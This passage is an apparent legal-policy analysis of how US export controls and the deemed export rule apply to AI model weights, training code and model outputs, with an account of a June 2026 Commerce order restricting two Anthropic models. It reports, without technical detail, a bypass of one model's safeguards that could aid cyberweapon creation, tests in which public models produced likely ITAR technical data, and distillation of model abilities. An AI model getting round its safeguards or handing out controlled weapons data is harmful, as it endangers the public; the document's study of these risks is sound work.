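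None of this measured the effect of the deemed export rule. Employers filed about 900 applications a year, and BIS rejected less than 1 percent of them. So few cases seem unlikely to have driven away large numbers of researchers. Critics who say that almost nobody applies for licenses therefore can't also blame the licensing process for a general loss of talent.

The rule could still do harm that doesn't appear in those figures. A manager might choose a citizen over a better-qualified foreigner to avoid the paperwork, and a foreign engineer who expects a long wait might go to a company in Canada. To detect such harm, researchers would need to compare hiring before and after a change in the rule.

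Two BIS rule changes could help test whether the deemed export rule deters hiring. When BIS removed the exception for civilian users in June 2020, employers lost an easy way to share some technology with Chinese engineers, while the exception for Indian engineers remained. A study could compare how many engineers from each country chip companies hired before and after, although the pandemic would make the results hard to interpret. The September 2024 change may offer a cleaner test, because its general license covers existing foreign staff but perhaps not new hires. If the rule deters hiring, firms affected by the change should have recruited fewer Chinese engineers since then than similar firms working with other technology.

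### Speech

The rule can require an engineer to get the government's permission before explaining a process to a foreign colleague, which is a form of speech. Some commenters told BIS in 2005 that this requirement was unconstitutional. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said the question was outside the scope of its review and referred it to the advisory committee, whose two recommendations did not address it.

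The best reply to critics is that the EAR doesn't restrict most public speech, because it excludes published information, fundamental research and university courses. A 1985 presidential directive says that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify anything it needs to protect. The rule mostly covers know-how that companies already keep secret for their own reasons.

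But the Inspector General saw these exclusions as loopholes. Researchers could claim that they plan to publish and later decide not to. A university can teach foreign students how to design high-performance machine tools in a catalog course, while a company would need a license to teach them the same material in a proprietary course. The government could close that gap by requiring licenses for the university's students too, but that would restrict what a professor may say in an ordinary class.

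## How the rules apply to AI model weights, code and outputs

Like the etcher firm, an AI developer has ordinary trade secrets. But its most valuable file contains model weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than written by a person, and its product can write new technical documents on request. Export officials designed their definitions for blueprints, recipes and conventional programs, and neither BIS nor DDTC has issued authoritative guidance on how those definitions apply to a model's answers.

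Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an unreleased language model, and many of its technical staff are foreign persons. The staff may have access to four things.

| What an employee may reach | What it consists of | Position under the EAR today |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training | No ECCN names them, so a general-purpose model's weights are probably EAR99 |
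| Source code and training methods | The programs that train and run the model, and the know-how behind them | The deemed export rule covers both, but most are probably EAR99 |
| The running model | A service that takes questions and returns answers | Using it is probably not an export in itself |
| Outputs | The text, code or designs the model produces | An answer may be controlled technology, depending on its content |

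### The life of ECCN 4E091

The Commerce Control List had an entry for AI model weights, ECCN 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security created it in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the "parameters" of closed-weight models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken 10^26 or more computing operations. The count included later training as well as the initial run, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

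A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform 10^19 a second in total and reach the threshold in about 116 days. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it generally perform better, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

BIS wanted to control the weights because the rest of a model is useless without them. Someone who has them can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily, and one stolen copy can spread anywhere. Exporting them to any country therefore required a license, though a license exception covered many transfers to companies from the United States and 18 partners. The entry did not cover published weights or closed models no more capable than the best published one.

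The rule was much more lenient toward foreign employees. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the worldwide license requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. A Chinese engineer at the San Francisco company could therefore have worked with the weights without a license, but emailing the same file to Shanghai would have required one, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. BIS had made a similar choice in 2022, when it excluded deemed exports from its advanced chip controls.

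The exemption covered "permanent regular employees", according to the law firms King & Spalding (*Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025) and Perkins Coie, so a short-term contractor or a visiting academic might not have qualified. It lifted only the worldwide requirement, which BIS had imposed for regional stability. The entry had a separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an employer with an Iranian engineer would have had to check that too.

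In practice, no company had to comply with the rule. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to Pillsbury. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

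ECCN 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 18 months after May 2025, when some commentators say the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the May press release was itself a "rule". BIS formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed.

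It mattered to exporters that the Diffusion Rule was unenforced rather than repealed. The rule had moved an older license requirement for advanced chips to another section of the EAR, and exporters asked BIS whether that requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that it still applied to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. An exporter who assumed in 2025 that the whole rule no longer applied could have shipped chips illegally.

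### Technology, source code or object code

Without an entry that names weights, a developer has to classify them under one of the EAR's general categories, and none fits well. The category matters because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code.

Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense, because programmers don't write or read them. They are more like object code, since a machine uses them and a person who opens the file learns almost nothing. But weights are numbers that a separate program multiplies and adds, whereas object code consists of instructions that a machine can run. If weights counted as object code, the company could give a copy to any foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export.

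In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described AI models as "software programs" but gave their weights a classification number with the letter E, which marks technology. Treating weights as technology is defensible because they are information needed to operate the model. The Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order takes the same view.

Weights don't easily meet the six-part definition of "use" technology. They help with operating a model, but it is hard to see how they would help anyone overhaul one. A lawyer could argue instead that weights are production technology, because loading them onto a server produces another working copy of the model. ECCN 4E091 avoided this problem by naming the parameters directly, but BIS has since removed the entry, so the problem has returned.

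BIS could also treat weights the way the EAR treats encryption software. According to a note in the control list, BIS controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" rather than for any information it contains, and treats it like a physical product for licensing. Weights fit the same description because they are valuable for what a computer can do with them. BIS also lets companies share encryption source code with foreign employees inside the United States. If it did the same for weights, it could restrict shipments abroad without requiring licenses for a developer's own staff, which is close to what it did in 2025. But the encryption provisions apply only to encryption, so a company can't rely on the analogy.

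Even if weights are technology, sharing them with most foreign employees requires a license only if an entry on the control list covers them. In a paper for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Kolja Brockmann explains that under the usual tests, technology has to be "required" for a listed item, and software generally has to be "specially designed or modified" for one. A general-purpose language model can help with radar design, but also with unrelated tasks such as tax returns, so it would normally meet neither test.

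A specialized model is more likely to meet them. Brockmann suggests looking at how developers built it, because how they select and label training data can reveal what they want the model to do. Suppose the San Francisco company trained a small model only on a defense contractor's confidential radar measurements, to improve a radar on the Munitions List. The weights could then be ITAR technical data. Calling them object code wouldn't help, since the ITAR has no exemption for sharing object code with foreign employees.

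### Source code and training methods

The deemed export rule clearly applies to the programs that train a model and to what engineers know about training it, but most of this code and knowledge is probably EAR99. SIPRI notes that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many applications that they usually aren't "required" technology, even when the finished model is controlled. Developers also publish many of these algorithms, so the EAR doesn't cover them.

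In the Diffusion Rule, BIS acknowledged that secret algorithmic advances had let closed developers get more capability from the same computing power. But ECCN 4E091 covered only a model's parameters, and BIS reasoned that outsiders could often find or reverse-engineer the architecture and supporting code more easily than they could train new weights. An unpublished training method that took years to develop can therefore be EAR99.

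The company still has to check for exceptions. If it designs its own chips, the design files may fall under 3E001. Code written for a particular controlled item could also have its own ECCN, and an EAR99 method can still need a license because of who receives it.

### Whether a model's answer can be controlled technology

In Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, Khawam and Schnabel argue that existing law already covers some model outputs, because the definitions of technology and technical data don't depend on who or what created the information. A missile schematic drawn by a model is as useful to a foreign military as one drawn by an engineer.

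This reading is probably right. If the law covered only information written by people, a company could avoid a license by asking a model to rewrite its controlled recipes. There is much less evidence on whether models produce controlled information often enough to matter.

The Law Reform Institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously helped DDTC decide which items the ITAR cover. The testers asked straightforward questions about several categories of defense articles on the Munitions List and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would likely qualify as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute is withholding the categories to avoid helping people evade the controls.

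Khawam and Schnabel present the test as a proof of concept. It does not show how often models produce such data, and nobody checked the answers' accuracy by building the items. Accuracy could matter legally as well as practically, since a wrong answer may not be "required" for anything. Keeping the categories secret is sensible, but it prevents other experts from repeating the test or disputing the classifications. The result also rests on an expert's opinion of what DDTC would likely decide, not on a decision by DDTC.

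Still, the testers used models with public safeguards and didn't try to defeat them. A developer's own staff could probably get more controlled information from a less restricted internal version.

### The objection that the information is already public

Models learn largely from public text, and neither the EAR nor the ITAR controls information that is already public. If an answer repeats a journal article, a foreign employee can read it as freely as the article. A large share of technical answers probably repeat public information in this way.

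Khawam and Schnabel reply that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in no single source, or extrapolate beyond those facts. They also point out that the ITAR's exclusion is narrower than the EAR's, because it covers particular channels, such as bookstores and public libraries, while the EAR's covers any public website. An answer based on a web page could therefore be outside the EAR but still count as technical data under the ITAR.

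The published-information exclusion is difficult to apply when every fact in a model's answer is public but the arrangement is new. If the answer supplies a working combination of process settings that no paper gives, the exclusion probably doesn't cover that combination, though a developer could argue that the answer contains nothing unpublished. Much of a process recipe's value lies in knowing which settings work together, and working that out from forty papers might take months.

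A developer might also argue that an answer from a public model counts as published, because anyone can ask the same question. Under the EAR, charging for a subscription wouldn't rule this out. Khawam and Schnabel disagree with the argument, because the model generates each response for one user rather than for the public. Either way, the argument doesn't help with an unreleased model, since the public can't question it.

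### The objection that the developer is not the exporter

Someone who uses a drawing program to design a missile part has not received the design from the program's maker. A developer could argue that its model is a similar tool, especially if the user supplied most of the ideas and the developer never saw the answer.

Khawam and Schnabel think the developer is the exporter, at least when it both builds and hosts a closed model. The EAR define an exporter as the person with authority to "determine and control" the sending of items out of the country. The developer is the most plausible candidate because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply, while the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

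Khawam and Schnabel concede that this puts developers in a difficult position. Classifying one answer can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misrepresent. Blocking every topic on the control lists would make the models much less useful for legitimate work, while foreign competitors might face no such limits. They therefore want the government to issue guidance and concentrate on the most sensitive fields.

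The objection is weaker when the user is an employee. An employer knows who its staff are, can check their status and decides what they work on. But the employer may have a different defense, since there is no deemed export when foreign nationals work with their own inventions. A foreign engineer who leads a model step by step to a new design could claim to have invented the design. Someone who typed one question and received a complete answer would find that claim hard to make.

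### An engineer who can copy the weights

Suppose a Chinese citizen on an H-1B maintains the San Francisco company's servers and can copy the unreleased model's weights. The model is general-purpose, and BIS has sent the company no special instructions.

The company probably doesn't need a license today. No ECCN lists the weights, and they are unlikely to be "required" for a listed item. Removing ECCN 4E091 made little difference to this engineer, who would have been exempt anyway as a regular employee. Even if the weights were controlled, giving the engineer permission to open the file would not be a release until the engineer used that permission.

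If the engineer takes a copy of the weights to Shanghai, that is an ordinary export, whatever their category. The control list might not require a license for it, but the export would need one if the company knew of a prohibited recipient or use, such as a military intelligence agency. The engineer would probably also be stealing a trade secret, which other laws cover.

It is unsettled whether the weights are technology and what it would mean to "reveal" them. A court could say that the file reveals nothing, because a person learns nothing from reading billions of numbers, or that handing it over is a written exchange of technology, because anyone who loads it onto a computer has the entire model. The company also can't assume that the weights will stay free of a license requirement, because BIS can impose one on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026.

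An employer may therefore need a license to show this engineer a few settings for a plasma etcher, but probably not to share a model that was very expensive to train.

### A researcher who queries an unreleased model

A second Chinese employee can't open the weights file but uses the model every day, mostly to write code and summarize papers. Using the model is probably not an export in itself. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* notes that BIS has historically allowed foreign users to run hosted software if they receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

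The last condition matters most. Suppose the researcher asks how to improve an etching step, and the model supplies an unpublished setting that is "required" for a 3B001 machine. If an older national security control applies, the company has probably released 3E001 technology without a license, even though nobody expected the answer.

The case is clearer if the model found the setting in a confidential file that a customer had uploaded. The model would then be passing on an existing document, and the company would be responsible just as if a colleague had forwarded it. The company should therefore make sure the model can't retrieve files the researcher isn't allowed to open.

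The law's requirements are much less clear when the model works out the setting itself. A company would normally apply for a license beforehand, but an application has to describe the technology, and the company doesn't know what the model will produce. It could request a license covering the fields the researcher works in, though BIS might find that too vague. No public BIS or DDTC decision settles whether an employer is liable for an unexpected answer. Until one does, a company can reduce its risk with the access limits and logs of an ordinary technology control plan.

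### An evaluator who tests for dangerous knowledge

The third employee tests whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, which developers need to know before they release it. BIS warned in the Diffusion Rule that models could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for such weapons.

When an evaluator's job is to look for controlled answers, the company can't say that one came as a surprise. If it expects the test to produce controlled technology, and the evaluator is a foreign person from a country for which that technology requires a license, it should get the license before the test. If the answers could be ITAR technical data, the company also has to check the evaluator's former citizenships, and it shouldn't expect to get a license for a Chinese evaluator.

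The company has to consider everyone who sees the model's answers. A foreign colleague who grades them or later reads the logs receives the same information as the person who typed the questions, but one who sees only a score, such as 62 out of 100, does not. The company could therefore have software grade the answers, or give the full text only to staff who need no license. It could also base some tests on published answers, although those tests may not show whether the model can go beyond the literature.

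Sending answers to an outside evaluator in London would be an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, not a deemed export, and the company would have to check the license requirements for that destination.

The main uncertainty is how much of a test's output is controlled. If a test produces 1,000 answers and an expert needs two hours to classify each one, classifying the answers from a single version of the model takes 2,000 hours, or about a year's work. A company that tests a new version every few weeks couldn't keep up. It will probably have to either treat whole subjects as controlled, which keeps some foreign specialists from reading answers they could lawfully see, or let them see the answers and risk an illegal export.

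## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license before foreign persons could use two of Anthropic's AI models, neither of which was on the control list. The order covered the company's employees as well as its customers. Commerce withdrew it after 18 days, before any court had decided whether using a model on someone else's server is an export.

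### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the two share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, who used it for defensive cybersecurity.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license to send either model abroad or release it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, Freifeld reported.

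The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston. The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticized the order, adds that customers don't state their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location.

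| Date in 2026 | What Commerce did | Position of Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a license for both models | Needed a license to use either model |
| June 26 | Exempted certain partners and Anthropic's foreign staff for Mythos 5 | Could use Mythos 5, but still needed a license for Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Lifted the controls on both models | Needed no license |

Anthropic restored public access to Fable on July 1.

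### Two accounts of the security concern

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort when the company refused.

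Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company said the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic later confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and said several less capable models had reproduced the results.

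The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. A person close to Anthropic told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's portrayal of the company as putting its product ahead of safety, though both accounts could be true if officials learned of the bypass only after the release.

Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The company reports that researchers at Commerce's AI testing center examined its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This result supports the company's general claim about Fable, but it doesn't settle whether officials had reason to act on June 12. In Mayer Brown's view, the finding of a military intelligence risk had some factual basis in the public record, given the models' reported offensive abilities.

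An existing dispute with Anthropic made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The R Street Institute objected that Commerce had imposed no similar controls on a competing model that was vulnerable to the same technique.

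During the two weeks of talks, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests. Adding it is consistent with either account, because a company might do so to fix a serious flaw or as a concession over a minor one.

### How an is-informed letter works

BIS usually creates a license requirement by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send one company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS doesn't have to publish it. Just Security reports that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

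If the Oregon etcher firm received a letter about its newest machine, it would have to stop the listed exports that day, while a competitor with a similar machine could continue. The firm could apply for a license, but reviews are so slow that a sudden license requirement is, in practice, a ban for at least several weeks. At BIS's 2025 pace, an AI developer that applied on June 12 would probably still have been waiting when Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

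BIS can also use a letter for items without their own ECCN. Some commentators wrote that Commerce had relied on ECCN 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights. Mayer Brown's description of the letter gives two other grounds, one in the EAR and one in the 2018 act.

### The military intelligence ground

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license for specific exports of any item subject to the regulations. To do so, BIS must find an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military intelligence user, or be put to a military intelligence use, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the order.

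The order went much further, covering every destination abroad and every foreign person. Commerce could argue that a ban limited to Chinese addresses would be easy to evade, because an intelligence service can open an account through a front company in Singapore. That concern is reasonable for anonymous customers, but it is a much weaker argument for excluding a Canadian engineer whose identity and work history Anthropic already knows. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using this ground to justify a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person.

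Whether such a broad order was justified also depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards work, which is disputed. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, on the theory that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop dangerous answers. If the filters worked as well as the company says, Commerce would have had less reason to bar all foreign nationals.

### The emerging technology ground

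Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld that Commerce had never used this power before.

Four House members, two from each party, questioned Commerce about its procedure in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked whether, before identifying the models as an emerging technology, Commerce had complied with the part of section 4817 that calls for an interagency process and public notice. They also requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether other developers would receive similar letters.

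It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". To qualify, it must be necessary for some other item, and according to Mayer Brown, the letter didn't identify the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. The firm believes this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, when officials had no reason to think of today's AI systems.

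### Whether using a hosted model is an export

An is-informed letter can require a license for an export, but it can't turn something else into an export. If a person who types a question into Fable receives no controlled item, an export license requirement doesn't apply to that person, however serious the security risk.

BIS had considered similar questions about cloud computing in three advisory opinions. The earliest (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009) was a reply to a company that let customers run programs on its computers over the internet. BIS said this service was not subject to the EAR because the company sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The company therefore didn't have to ask about the customer's nationality. It would be exporting, however, if it also sent software or an unpublished technical manual that the EAR covered.

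Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that, under a 2011 BIS opinion, a cloud provider needed no deemed export licenses for foreign IT workers who had access to customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. The opinion is of limited help to an AI developer, because an engineer who works on an unreleased model has access to the employer's own technology, not a customer's. Nixon Peabody (2011) also cautioned that BIS's cloud opinions covered a limited range of situations.

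The closest comparison to a hosted model is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company wanted to let foreign users run software on an American server without downloading it. BIS said this did not export the software, because users sent in their data and got processed data back. It reached the same conclusion for foreign government users of certain encryption software, a sensitive category. Someone who sends a question to Fable and gets an answer is using the model in much the same way.

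But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". The opinions therefore count against requiring a license for all use of a model, though they don't protect a developer whose model gives a foreign user a controlled recipe.

Commerce may not be bound by these opinions in a new situation. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. The company in that case couldn't see what its customers were running, while an AI developer built the program that writes the answers and can monitor those answers. Still, companies have relied on the opinions for years, and Mayer Brown notes that BIS kept them on its website.

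### Arguments for treating access as a release

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably argue that access to a model can amount to a release of its technology because of distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If a competitor can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, keeping the weights on an American server does not fully protect the technology.

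The essay replies that the mere possibility of extraction has not counted as a release before. A determined programmer can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule still excludes object code. This comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code to Shanghai is an export, so it helps Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco more than its customers abroad. Distillation also requires very many questions, so a limit on suspicious volumes of use would address it more precisely than a ban on foreign persons.

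Commerce could instead base a control on a model's answers. Rozenshtein considers it arguable that some answers are technology, for example those necessary for developing controlled hacking tools. But the letter named the models and did not identify any controlled answers. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that answers a model has not yet produced offer at most potential access to technology, which BIS does not treat as a release.

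Ordinary users might also cite the exclusion for published software, since Fable was open to the public. An obvious weakness is that customers could use the model but not get a copy of it. The argument would not cover Mythos, which only selected partners could use.

The order was easier to defend legally as it applied to employees who could open the weights, because weights probably count as "technology" under the export rules. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers but would still restrict Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

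### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill on this question when Commerce sent the letter. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) would amend the 2018 act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, and The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page records a vote of 369 to 22.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. At the least, the vote suggests that many House members thought existing law was not clear enough.

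The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August 2026. Unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. If it becomes law, BIS will have a much better legal basis for controlling hosted models, though it will still have to decide which models to control and whose access to restrict.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

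Legion LegalTech, an American startup with developers working from Canada, was building Fable into software for drafting and managing legal cases. On June 23 it sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026).

Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 act and that no export classification covered access to a hosted model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. The lack of a classification may not have been decisive, since BIS can use an is-informed letter for an item without one. Legion's better argument was that using the model involved no export.

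Legion also claimed that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and films and that Congress has protected from some sanctions. That protection is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but Commerce cited a different law. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the EAR has no identical limit, though its exclusion for published material serves a similar purpose.

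Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. The court never ruled on that question or on what counts as an export, so neither Commerce nor an AI developer can cite the case to support its reading of the law.

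### What happened to foreign staff

The order cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from both models. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals, but the company has not published a figure. NDTV, citing the New York Times, reported that nearly a week after the order, many workers still had little idea why the government had acted.

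Such an order would affect fewer people than some critics claimed, because many foreign-born staff at AI developers are now citizens or permanent residents. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) wrote that people born abroad make up as much as 70 percent of technical staff at leading AI developers, and concluded that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most of the engineers there. The share who would lose access is smaller than 70 percent and could be well under half.

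The R Street Institute said the deemed export rule made compliance "completely impossible", and gave the example of a foreign-born engineer in a San Francisco office. That is a fair description of compliance for customers, but not for employees. The etcher firm can look up which of its engineers are foreign persons and close their accounts. An AI developer can do the same, although 90 minutes on a Friday evening is very little time without a prepared list.

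Lutnick's June 26 letter greatly eased the restrictions on foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the exemption, which covered the partners named in an annex, their foreign national employees, and "Anthropic's foreign national employees". The quoted text doesn't distinguish among foreign employees by nationality or mention individual licenses.

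For four days after the exemption, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos without a license but still needed one for Fable, the same underlying model with more safeguards. The government probably exempted Mythos first because restoring it to organizations that defend critical infrastructure was urgent. The exemption also suggests that Anthropic's foreign employees had never been the government's main concern, because the new filter for Fable would not explain why they could now be trusted with the less restricted model.

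### Reports of a wider ban on foreign staff

Before sending the June letter, administration officials had floated the idea of going further and barring foreign employees at American AI developers from the most advanced models, according to a report by the technology news site The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order on AI. The government has not published such a proposal, so it is unclear how far the discussions went, which employees the ban would have covered, or whether officials had worked out a legal basis.

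The letter to Anthropic revived the industry's worries. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) summarizes a message to OpenAI staff from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, which The Information had reported. Kwon said OpenAI had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. The company was still trying to work out what the action against Anthropic meant for others.

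More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* warned that a blunt restriction could split teams, slow fixes to software flaws and encourage less visible workarounds. These harms are plausible, but the order ended too soon for anyone to measure them. The signatories and their employers also had an interest in regaining access to useful tools.

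About a week before the order, the administration had offered to help AI companies vet their personnel. That offer would make little sense if the government intended to exclude all foreign staff.

### After the controls ended

Lutnick's June 30 letter withdrew the license requirement and recorded three commitments by Anthropic. According to Spencer Fane, the company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for model releases, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments specifically concerns foreign employees. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, objects that the letter gives no criteria for reimposing it and no right to a hearing or appeal.

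The settlement applied only to Anthropic and the two models, so it leaves open whether another developer's foreign staff may use an unreleased model. Mayer Brown offers two readings of the June 12 letter. Under the broad reading, a company could need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI systems. Under the narrow reading, Commerce was responding to the dangerous cyber abilities of two models and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. The quick exemption for Anthropic's staff fits the narrow reading better.

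Mayer Brown suggests BIS could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a control under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent place on the control list. Developers would then know which technical features make a model subject to control, and could check their own models before giving staff access.

The government has since dealt with other developers less formally. On June 26, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model more widely in July, after the administration approved. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that companies can hardly treat such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI's public statement addressed which customers would get the model and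 didn't mention the company's foreign employees.

In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether it includes terms for foreign staff. BIS's November 2026 rule addresses remote access to advanced chips rather than to models. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's main changes includes nothing about which employees may use an AI developer's models.

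## Setting internal access rules for unreleased AI models

After Commerce withdrew its order on June 30, Anthropic could again decide which employees used Fable and Mythos. The EAR require licenses for some releases of controlled technology but otherwise let developers set their own access rules. The technology control plans of chip makers and defense contractors are an obvious starting point, but AI developers have to change them considerably.

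### Listing the assets

The etcher firm's plan is mostly about folders and rooms. An AI developer's list might include:

- the weights of each unreleased model
- training code and methods, including ideas nobody has written down
- the running model, in versions with and without safeguards
- the answers from tests for dangerous abilities, and the logs that contain them
- encryption keys, and the settings that turn safeguards off
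- other companies' controlled files, such as a customer's chip designs

Weights are the easiest of these to secure because a developer can keep them on a few protected servers. Training methods are much harder to secure. RAND, an American research organization, calls them "algorithmic insights" and notes that they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, so they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. It warns that a leak could save an adversary years of work.

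Most of this list is probably EAR99, including the weights of a general-purpose model. A plan that covered only what needs an export license would leave out the developer's most valuable secrets.

### Vetting in proportion to harm

In July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel proposed in Just Security that AI developers adapt the technology control plan and vet each employee in proportion to the harm that person's access could cause.

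| Employees | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Most staff | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted parties |
| Those who query unreleased models or run weapons or cyber tests | A review of substantive contacts with countries of concern, modeled on the ITAR |
| The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting |

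For the last group, they suggest adapting SEAD-4, the guidelines federal agencies use to decide who may hold a security clearance. SEAD-4 covers foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, among other things. An American engineer with large gambling debts could fail the financial part even though the deemed export rule would never apply to them.

Khawam and Schnabel expect that a small number of roles will still need a license after vetting, mostly roles held by Chinese nationals. The ITAR is a harder problem because the State Department refuses licenses for Chinese nationals and a developer can't always predict which rules a model's answer will fall under. They propose keeping these employees out of work designed to produce weapons-related answers, such as some chemical and biological tests, but letting them use the models for other work.

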